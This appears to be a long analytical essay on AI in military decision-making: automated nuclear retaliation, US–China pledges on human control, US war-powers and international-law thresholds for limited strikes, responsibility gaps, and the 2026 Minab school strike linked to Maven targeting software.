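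The best reply to this challenge is that a large-scale war needs much more than a first exchange. Governments have to mobilise forces, spend money and keep fighting, and an underwater vehicle cannot do any of this. The earlier evidence on inadvertent war suggested that few conflicts begin without policymakers' authorisation. An automated defence could therefore start a small clash and still leave people to decide whether a war followed.

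This reply is convincing when the losses are machines and the two states are otherwise at peace. It is less convincing when the vehicles have sunk two crewed warships or a cruise ship. The victims' government may feel it has no choice but to go to war, especially if it was already in a crisis with State A or thinks the sinking began a larger attack. Its leaders would still formally make the decision, but the machine's action would have influenced it more than any adviser could. The reply does not work at all for an automated system whose first response is itself a catastrophe.

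### Automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union came close to building such a system. Its "Dead Hand", also called Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors registered one, the system checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official still had to launch the missiles, but would do so based on the system's conclusions.

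A few analysts want something similar today. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave leaders so little time. An enemy has less reason to attempt a first strike if it knows that even a successful one will bring retaliation. But such a system would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from, and hackers might break into it. Nearly all scholars, including those fairly optimistic about AI in early warning, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

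Schwartz and Horowitz studied another reason for automation, that it could make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to launch against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. The usual comparison is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might commit a leader to a threat in the same way, since the consequences of a nuclear war would not affect a computer's decision unless its programmers had included them.

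They tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly varied whether the threat was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and backed by an automated system. Participants found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. Each of the three studies provided some evidence that automation added to the effect of an explicit threat, but the researchers called this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

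Automating the threat had drawbacks for the state making it. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and be less willing to disarm. The public also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with an automated threat than with a non-automated one, but the members of parliament did not.

The results are only modest evidence about a real crisis. Participants were told that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and also that it could not switch the system off. Otherwise the enemy could still expect it to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call automation incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it. Their finding is still troubling, because a state that hopes to gain leverage from automation has a reason not to promise that humans will stay in control.

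### What governments have promised

Some governments have promised to keep humans in control anyway. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that President Biden, when he issued a memorandum on AI in October 2024, repeated his administration's position that a human should always remain "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November, he and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) adds that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, but that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow.

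The newest pledge goes beyond nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the more general account from China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

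TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. The word "major" is a serious weakness because an underwater vehicle that fires a warning shot is not launching a major operation, and neither is a program that disables a foreign server. The pledge, as Bessent described it, might therefore permit small automated responses that could grow into a larger conflict.

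Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that trust is very low and that neither the United States nor China has much incentive to restrict itself on AI if it doubts that the other will do the same.

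### A human in the loop who relies on the machine

A government may keep its promise of human control and still leave the human with little to decide. Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. AI has combined the sensor data, estimated a 95 per cent chance that the attack is real and ranked the possible responses. The president gives the order, so a human controls the decision, but everything the president knows about the attack has come through the software. The Biden administration's wording is better on this point than the joint statement with Xi because it also requires human involvement in informing the decision, though a human could meet that requirement by reading out the system's conclusion.

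The problem could begin long before any missile warning. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet officials put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise. People were in control throughout, but they were frightened partly by analysis that reflected their own assumptions.

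Erskine and Miller think that today's AI makes deferring to AI more tempting. Language models imitate human reasoning so well that leaders may believe a recommendation results from careful and even ethical deliberation. They may then follow it too readily, or give an automated defence more authority than they would give a system that looked like a machine. Deeks and colleagues doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" solves this, because people disagree about what role, information and power the human needs.

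Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 suggests a more practical test. He had his own reason to doubt the computer's missile warning, since he thought a real American attack would hardly begin with only five missiles. A government could ask whether an officer in his position today would have a way to check a warning independently, such as a separate radar network or a direct line to the other side, and enough time to use it. Without these, the officer can only repeat what the system reports.

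## Legal thresholds that depend on expected scale and duration

Requiring human control of a strike doesn't settle who has to approve it. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long ordered smaller operations without asking it. Their lawyers distinguish these operations from war by their expected size, length and danger, so an estimate of escalation risk can help determine whether Congress gets a vote. International law has no such exemption for small operations, but it also relies on predictions, mainly about what an enemy will do next.

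### The nature, scope and duration test

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal advice that the executive branch treats as binding. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* describes the office's test for when a president may use force without Congress. The operation must serve an important national interest, which rules out very little, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. The lawyers consider what kind of forces will take part, whether the opponent is a state, how many people may die, how long the fighting may last and whether it could escalate. Neither Congress nor the courts have ever endorsed the test.

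The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) concluded that the president did not need prior congressional approval for limited operations there. Under the office's standard, quoted in Take Care's *Apparent Administration Justifications for Legality of Strikes Against Syria*, an operation generally counts as a "war" only if it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements," typically with American personnel at significant risk for a substantial period. The office has treated ground troops as a greater problem than air strikes because they are hard to withdraw and fighting around them may escalate, which could leave Congress in a war it no longer has a real chance to refuse.

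The April 2018 strikes on Syria fit the test fairly well. The United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three chemical weapons facilities, and the missiles hit within a few minutes of each other. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities*, the United States coordinated airspace use with Russia beforehand and chose sites where it was less likely to hit Russian forces. The Office counted these precautions in the operation's favour, along with its short duration and the absence of ground troops.

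The raid on Caracas was a harder case, and the office's December 2025 memo shows how the treatment of escalation has changed. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* analyses the memo in detail. The office's lawyers said the most difficult part of their analysis was the danger that the raid would lead to war. They asked whether heavy American losses might force a larger response, and whether the raid might leave Venezuela in civil unrest. Officials assured them that there was no contingency plan for either, and the lawyers concluded that neither possibility had to count against the raid.

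Just Security objects that this rewards a government for failing to plan, whereas in 2018 the lawyers gave credit for planning. The objection seems right, because the absence of a plan for war is almost no evidence of how likely war is. Even a rough forecast would have been more relevant.

The memo also combined precedents that depended on different limits. The lawyers had approved the 1994 deployment to Haiti partly because ground troops would arrive without a prior bombardment, and the bombing of Libya partly because no invasion would follow. The raid on Caracas involved both bombing and ground troops. The authors thought that even losing the entire strike force would probably not amount to the sustained casualties that would make the operation a war in the constitutional sense, and compared this with the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam.

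Commentators on the attacks on Iran agreed more on how little the test constrains than on the test itself. Jack Goldsmith, who once served in the office, wrote in Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* that he did not know whether the strikes of June 2025 were lawful, because the constitutional law of war powers is "inscrutable". Rachel VanLandingham, a law professor, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack of February 2026 was legally less ambiguous than those strikes. That campaign aimed to destroy a large state's missiles and navy, so it was hard to call limited even before it began. But Goldsmith observed in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that courts have never set limits in this area, and that Congress and the public rarely do so before a disaster.

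### When a low estimate proves wrong

Suppose the government in the depot example is American, and a model estimates a 4 per cent chance that the strike will lead to sustained fighting with the militia's patron within 30 days. The lawyers might write that the operation involves one missile and no ground troops, will last a few minutes, is aimed at a militia and carries a low risk of escalation. The risk of escalation is a prediction about what a foreign government will do, but it may look as firm as the details of the American plan listed in the same sentence.

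The office's opinions set no numerical limit, so lawyers could call either 4 or 15 per cent "low". The 30-day period also matters, because the June 2025 strikes would easily have passed a test that covered only that period.

Now suppose the estimate is wrong. The patron fires missiles at an American base and kills 40 soldiers, and six weeks of air strikes follow. The error doesn't invalidate the original advice, because the test concerns what the president anticipated. The lawyers can assess the next round separately, and the president now has a stronger argument for defending American forces. Congress may still vote, but deciding whether to stop a war while troops are under fire is much harder than deciding beforehand whether to authorize it.

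The operation over Libya also outgrew its original aim, despite the legal opinion from April 2011. It came to involve thousands of flights and cost more than $1 billion, Lawfare reports. Goldsmith, quoted by the Cato Institute, wrote that it became harder each day to present the mission as limited.

An AI estimate could also make the test stricter. If a model had put the chance of prolonged unrest in Venezuela at 30 per cent, the lawyers would have found it harder to dismiss that risk by pointing out that nobody had a plan for it. For the same reason, officials who expect an unwelcome estimate may decide not to ask for one.

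The legal literature on these operations describes no public example of a government using an AI forecast in its legal advice. Just Security's analysis of the Venezuela memo mentions intelligence and assurances that officials gave the lawyers, but no AI forecast. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) discusses how states could use AI to judge the legality of self-defence, but it gives no example either. This absence is weak evidence that no government has done so, because the US government published the Venezuela memo only with heavy redactions and has not released its opinion on the strikes against alleged drug boats. An AI estimate could also have reached the lawyers as part of an ordinary intelligence assessment.

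### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to limit wars that it had not approved. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or to where hostilities are clearly imminent. *Military Action and Venezuela*, a brief by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, says the report must describe the operation's expected scope and duration. Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must end it within 60 days after the report is due. The president can extend the deadline by up to 30 days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

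The 60-day limit should apply to operations that turn out longer than predicted, because it does not depend on the forecast. Presidents have weakened it by disputing the meaning of "hostilities". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* explains that the House committee behind the law meant the word to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Since 1975, the executive branch has preferred a narrower definition, which requires American units to be actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

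When the Libyan operation reached its 60th day, the Obama administration argued that it no longer amounted to hostilities. It said that the mission, the exposure of American forces, the military means and the risk of escalation were all limited. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, but the administration adopted the argument anyway. The limited risk of escalation had therefore helped to justify both starting the operation without Congress and continuing it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under a Democratic chairman, approved a text saying that the operation did constitute hostilities.

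In November 2025, the Trump administration made a related argument about its strikes on boats. An official said the strikes were not hostilities because drones carried out most of them from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. On this reasoning, a campaign fought entirely with unmanned weapons might never reach the 60-day limit, however many people it killed. Automation would then remove the campaign from Congress's control even if no AI system had recommended it.

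The war with Iran tested the limit again. Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March 2026, so the deadline fell on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April (Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026) quotes the letter). But the American navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April American forces had disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire and seized it. Within days of the letter, the two sides exchanged fire again in the Strait of Hormuz.

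*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains the theory behind the letter, which is that if hostilities end and later resume, the president files a new report and gets another 60 days. Critics call this "salami slicing". The Reagan administration used the theory for at least ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, and President Biden later used it for rounds of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. Under this theory, the July 2026 campaign, which lasted nearly two weeks, would have had its own 60-day limit.

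Anderson notes that earlier presidents mostly used the argument for incidents they could plausibly call separate, with no clear expectation of more fighting. Trump, however, was repeatedly threatening to resume the attack. A forecast could matter because the law also covers imminent hostilities. If the government's own software had estimated an 80 per cent chance of renewed fighting within a month, the claim that hostilities were over would have been hard to defend. Anderson still thinks the law has some effect, because presidents adjust operations so that they can claim to comply, and lawsuits are possible, though unlikely to succeed.

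### What the UN Charter permits

These American rules govern who may approve a strike, while international law determines whether it is lawful towards the other state. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The prohibition covers small strikes too. In the Venezuela memo, the government's lawyers accepted that the raid would be a use of force and made no case for self-defence. They avoided the problem by advising that, under domestic law, international law did not restrict the president.

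States disagree about how serious an attack must be before the victim may respond with force. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice defined an armed attack as a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. On this view, some attacks are illegal but too small to justify an armed response. The United States holds that any illegal use of force counts as an armed attack.

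The Court's threshold keeps a minor border clash from becoming a legal ground for war, but it can leave the victim of small, repeated attacks without a lawful armed response. The American view lets such victims respond with force, but it extends that right to more states, including one that has just suffered an unlawful American raid. A government that expects its limited strike to stay limited should therefore prefer the Court's threshold for the adversary's reply and the American one for its own.

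Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Roscini explains that necessity means the victim has no reasonable alternative to force. The victim must have reasonably expected peaceful measures to fail, but need not have tried them first. For proportionality, most scholars compare the response with what is needed to stop the attack, rather than with the damage the attack did. They consider how long the response lasts, where it takes place, what it targets, which weapons it uses and how much harm it causes.

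In the depot case, the drone attack is already over, so a strike meant only to punish the militia would be an unlawful reprisal. The government can claim self-defence if the attack was part of a continuing campaign, so the legality of the strike depends partly on a prediction that the militia will attack again. Roscini suggests that AI could estimate this, much as software already helps some American courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. AI could also estimate whether a protest to the patron state would work. A necessary strike must still be aimed at the militia. Army bases of the state where the militia operates are lawful targets only if the militia uses them or that state is responsible for the attack.

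Roscini doubts that programmers can turn "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. A reliable forecast might still raise the standard a state has to meet, because the legality of its decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time. If a government's own system predicted that lodging a protest would probably stop the drones, and ministers ordered a strike without lodging one first, they would have trouble showing that force was necessary.

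Proportionality also limits how far an operation can be split into strikes that are judged separately. When Iran sued over American attacks in 1987 and 1988, the International Court of Justice looked at the scale of the whole American operation of April 1988 rather than at one strike in isolation. The United States itself argued that its response should be measured against a recurring pattern of Iranian attacks, although it had reported the clashes to Congress as separate incidents, as Just Security notes.

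The Trump administration faced the same tension in 2026. In a memo that the State Department published on 21 April, nearly two months into the war, its legal adviser argued that the United States had acted partly in collective self-defence at Israel's request (Jewish Insider, *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request*, 2026). Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* reports that Christopher Fonzone, a former government lawyer, thought the strongest argument available, though perhaps not a winning one, was that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Iran. That argument works best if the conflict is continuous, but ten days after the memo Trump told Congress that the hostilities had ended. The argument also relies less on a forecast, because it doesn't require showing that a new attack was about to begin.

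### Predicted attacks and false alarms

Forecasts matter most when no attack has happened yet. Several scholars accept force against an imminent attack, but Roscini finds no basis in the Charter or in general state practice for force against one that is merely possible. He considers an attack imminent only if it is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything but force. Others would allow a state to act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack. Deeks and colleagues report that they would allow this especially against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction.

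Suppose a system estimates an 85 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will attack within six months. On the strict view, the attack is not imminent, because six months leaves plenty of time for diplomacy. On the looser view, the government could cite the forecast as evidence of a threat and argue that it must act now, because the neighbour will move its missiles into deep tunnels next week and this is the last chance to destroy them.

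Some commentators go further and argue that if AI predicts attacks better than people do, the law should allow states to act earlier. Roscini answers that a probability is not a certainty, and that world politics has far more variables than a game of chess. He adds that even a correct prediction would not prove that force was necessary, since an earlier warning gives a state more time to prevent the attack peacefully. The argument about time is stronger because it holds however accurate the software becomes. Better forecasting should usually weaken the case for striking first. The tunnels are an exception only if diplomacy has no realistic chance in the months that remain.

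Even a good warning system may produce many false alarms, because most warnings of a rare event can be wrong. A state that acted on a false alarm would be attacking a country that had not attacked it and might never have done so. If the strike was serious enough, the target would have a right to use force in self-defence. As the earlier discussion of automated defences showed, it is unsettled whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse the first state. The International Court of Justice has called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which leaves little room for deferring to a government's confidence in its software.

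The mistake might also never be discovered. The government can say that it prevented the attack if the neighbour does nothing after the strike, or that the prediction was right if the neighbour retaliates. Investigators would need evidence of what the neighbour was planning before the strike, which the neighbour would have good reason to keep secret.

### The crime of aggression

Most illegal uses of force make a state responsible without making anyone a criminal. The exception is the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, defines this crime narrowly. Only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. A president or a chief of the armed forces might qualify, but an analyst who passed on a forecast normally would not.

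The act must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". Bombing another state's territory and blockading its ports are both on the treaty's list of acts of aggression, but neither is criminal unless it meets this standard. When the treaty's members adopted the definition in 2010, they agreed that none of the three qualities could meet the standard alone. An unlawful strike on one depot might therefore fall below it because of its small scale, and a strike with a seriously arguable legal justification might do so because of its character.

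The members also agreed that a court should consider an act's consequences, so it is somewhat uncertain how a court would treat a leader who orders a limited strike that starts a large war. A low escalation estimate would be evidence that the leader expected a small operation, but would not change its actual scale. The treaty also doesn't specify whether a court may combine twenty minor strikes to reach the required gravity and scale. In practice, few leaders risk prosecution, because the Court cannot try citizens of states outside the treaty for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case, and the United States, Israel and Iran are all outside it.

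### Scrutiny in proportion to danger

These thresholds make sense because a legislature cannot debate every rescue or missile interception, and a brief operation may depend on secrecy. Decisions that could kill thousands of people and are hard to reverse warrant more scrutiny. In the Syrian strikes, the prospect of legal review also gave planners a reason to avoid Russian forces and keep the operation short. On this view, escalation risk belongs in the American test, because a small strike that is likely to start a war should receive as much scrutiny as a war.

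Critics point to how governments have used the thresholds. The officials who want an operation also supply the estimate that exempts it from a vote, and no court reviews that estimate. Just Security notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions usually record the operations its lawyers approved, not those they rejected, so each approval can become a precedent for a slightly larger operation. Lawfare concludes that the test hardly constrains air and drone strikes, even when they risk escalation. A president can also order a dozen strikes that each pass the test, even though together they carry a risk of war well above what Congress would have considered small.

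The rationale justifies having a threshold, but the record supports the critics on how the American one works. Its main fault is that nothing happens automatically when a forecast proves wrong. The 60-day limit was supposed to fix that, but presidents have interpreted it so that a ceasefire or a change of mission can restart the count. More accurate forecasts would not correct this. A more useful rule would require a president to give Congress the escalation estimate before a strike, including the period it covers and the risk from earlier strikes, and to seek a vote if the fighting exceeded the scale or duration the estimate assumed. The rule would work the same way whether the estimate came from software or an experienced ambassador.

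## Who is responsible when an algorithm recommended the strike

Rules about who must approve a strike do not determine who should answer for it when it goes wrong. Suppose the cabinet orders the missile strike on the militia's depot, but a rival group had sent the drone that the attribution software traced to the militia. The strike kills a family of five in the guards' quarters, whom the four-day-old image did not show. The patron state shells a base in reply. A dozen people and several programs contributed to this result, including the program that recommended the target.

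Responsibility can mean four things here. People are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which depends on what they knew, what they could have found out and what they could have done. Political responsibility is a duty to explain a decision to parliament and the public and to accept the consequences, so a defence minister may have to resign over an error she could not have prevented. Criminal responsibility requires proof that a particular person committed a defined offence with the necessary state of mind. A state is responsible for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, even those of a junior officer, and must stop those acts and make reparation.

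Compensation often comes without an admission of legal liability or a criminal conviction. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, and no court convicted anyone.

### What each person knew and could control

In the depot case, the prime minister had the most control and some of the poorest information. She could have refused the strike, delayed it or sent a protest instead, but she had heard only three confident findings. Her lack of information is a weaker excuse than it seems, because she could have asked how old the image was and who else might have sent the drone. The commander knew the weapon and the timing, and could have sent a surveillance drone to check the site again. If ten minutes over the site would have shown washing on a line, the commander's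 failure to check is a serious fault.

The analyst knew about the 25 per cent chance that the militia was innocent. She could not stop the strike, but she controlled how the paper described that doubt. If she left it out, she is to blame for misleading the cabinet, though the cabinet still made the choice.

Developers control a model's training data and the product's warnings. They know how they trained and tested the model, but they may never have heard of the depot. Their company decides whom to sell to, what to promise and when to withdraw support. Neither can normally foresee a particular strike, so they are mostly responsible for faults that would show up in many strikes, such as a score that looks more certain than it is.

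*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes a less familiar group between developers and users, the "integrators" who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing databases, procedures and training. In the depot case, an integrator might have decided whether the targeting screen displayed the age of each image. The paper argues that people overlook integrators who do their job well, and usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error".

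The state is the hardest candidate for responsibility to describe, because it can have information that no responsible official has. If a border police file recorded that the family had moved into the guards' quarters, the state had that information even though the commander did not. The state also sets budgets, staffing and doctrine, and it is the only candidate that will still exist in twenty years to pay compensation.

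### The responsibility gap and the decision to rely on a machine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by machines that learn. We ordinarily hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The maker and the user of a learning system cannot foresee everything it will do, so there may be harms for which neither meets these conditions. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for some of the deaths such weapons would cause.

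On the usual view, a person who chooses to rely on a system is responsible for that choice. If a minister ordered strikes on the advice of an astrologer, his inability to foresee her recommendations or explain how she reached them would make his conduct worse, not excuse it. An opaque program with a good record deserves more trust than an astrologer, but the minister needs to know that record.

This reply works well for decision support, because a person decides whether to act on the recommendation. But if the software had passed demanding tests and the minister had checked what could reasonably be checked, the deaths may be nobody's fault. The same is true when a careful government acts on information from a trusted human agent who turns out to be wrong, so this kind of case did not begin with AI. The reply is also weaker when the person has less room to choose. An officer with 20 seconds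 for each target can do little except approve, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

The gap in responsibility is widest in criminal law. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and an officer who trusted an algorithm's recommendation too readily may have had neither. Software could make such cases more common by dividing the work among people who each do a small part of it. But the state still has a duty to compensate, and a parliament can still dismiss a minister.

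Another problem, Toni Erskine has warned, is that leaders may treat the machine itself as the responsible agent. Leaders impressed by a language model's imitation of reasoning might make "mistaken (perhaps wishful)" attributions of agency, as Erskine and Miller put it, and feel that the machine has let them "off the moral hook". The harm begins before the strike, because leaders who expect no blame have less reason to be careful.

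A leader may find it convenient to blame a program without sincerely believing that the program is an agent. The public has good reason to reject this excuse whatever it thinks about machine minds, because a program cannot resign, compensate a family or serve a sentence. There is little evidence so far that leaders blame programs for their uses of force. They have other excuses, the oldest being that nobody can know what happened.

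### Wars have authors, but a series of strikes may not

The public usually knows who decided to start a large-scale war, as it does for the attack on Iran in February 2026. A president addresses the nation, a cabinet meets, a legislature votes or objects that it was not given a vote, and historians later argue about a small number of people.

Limited strikes can be much harder to trace to anyone. Leaders may approve a general policy and leave individual targets to commanders, who work from lists that others have prepared. Suppose five regional commanders each have authority to approve strikes that carry no more than a 2 per cent risk of war, and each approves seven in a year. If the risks are independent, each commander has accepted up to about a 13 per cent chance of starting a war. Together they have accepted up to about a 51 per cent chance, though no commander or minister considered the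 combined risk.

Each commander could truthfully say that every strike was within the limit. Whoever delegated the authority without limiting how often the commanders could use it is responsible for the total. Software makes that responsibility easier to overlook because it can score each strike and record each approval separately, and all of the scores and records can be in order. The law adds to the difficulty because the crime of aggression applies only to people who can direct a state's action, and a regional commander usually cannot.

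Limited force has one advantage for accountability. A single strike leaves a fairly short trail, with one target, one approval and a few hours of logs, whereas the causes of a war include years of policy. An investigator with access to the records could establish much more about the depot strike than about the origins of most wars. Getting that access is difficult, as the best-known recent case shows.

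### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Death tolls vary by source and date. In late March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The human rights group GICJ reports that the chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran also gave the figure as 168 that month.

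Later counts are lower. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156 dead, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. In September, the UN mission spoke of over 150 dead, about 120 of them children, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *US Suspected Of War Crimes In Iran, Says United Nations Mission*. Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated on 8 October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A death toll in the upper 150s seems most likely. Of the pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, though many reports call the school a girls' school.

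The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures and no single catastrophic decision.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting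 officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes information about the school that anyone could have found with a search engine.

### What Maven did and did not do

According to Bloomberg's text, as the Los Angeles Times printed it, personnel fed the site of the school into Maven along with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". On this account, the military already had the site on file, so Maven did not discover it. Maven may have moved the site up the list, and it evidently did not flag a problem. Later articles, such as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), are less careful and say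 Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target.

AI at least informed the choice of the school. Whether it shaped the choice depends on what planners would have done without it. They might well have struck the site anyway, since the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list and the database recorded the site as the navy's. Nothing published shows that AI determined the choice. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites Admiral Cooper's statement that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

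The more serious charge is that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it was unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier.

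Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error, but mapping the civilians near a target was part of the team's job.

Several layers of review can provide much less protection than they appear to. If five reviewers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of catching a bad target, only about one bad target in 400 gets past all of them. But each may check lightly because four others and a computer will also look. If each then catches only 10 per cent of bad targets, about 59 per cent get past all five, although every reviewer can still say that the target went through five reviews.

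According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied the old data. They are right about where the error began, but they separate humans from AI too sharply, because people also decide how to use the software. The officials who could have updated the database could also have asked what the software checked.

### The UN mission's findings and the Pentagon's silence

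On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission meant that those responsible knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck it anyway. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

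The mission also found that the missiles had hit their intended target, the school. Newsbomb, a Greek news site, reports that the mission based its view that the United States was responsible partly on press accounts of the military's preliminary inquiry and on the fact that only the United States used Tomahawks in Iran. A State Department official told reporters that Washington did not consider the findings credible.

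The mission's account differs from Bloomberg's in a way that matters for blame. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. Bloomberg's officials described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true, but someone acting on a fresh report about one man has a particular reason to look at the building that day, and a better chance of noticing that it is a school.

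A finding of reasonable grounds falls well short of a conviction. Courts try individuals, and the mission's published conclusion is about the United States. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked in March whether those responsible should have known that a school was there. One American analyst had seen the changes seven years earlier, which makes part of the answer fairly clear, but it is still unknown whether anyone who approved the strike had heard of them.

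The Pentagon could answer much of this but has not. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Admiral Cooper ordered the inquiry in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The next day, President Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

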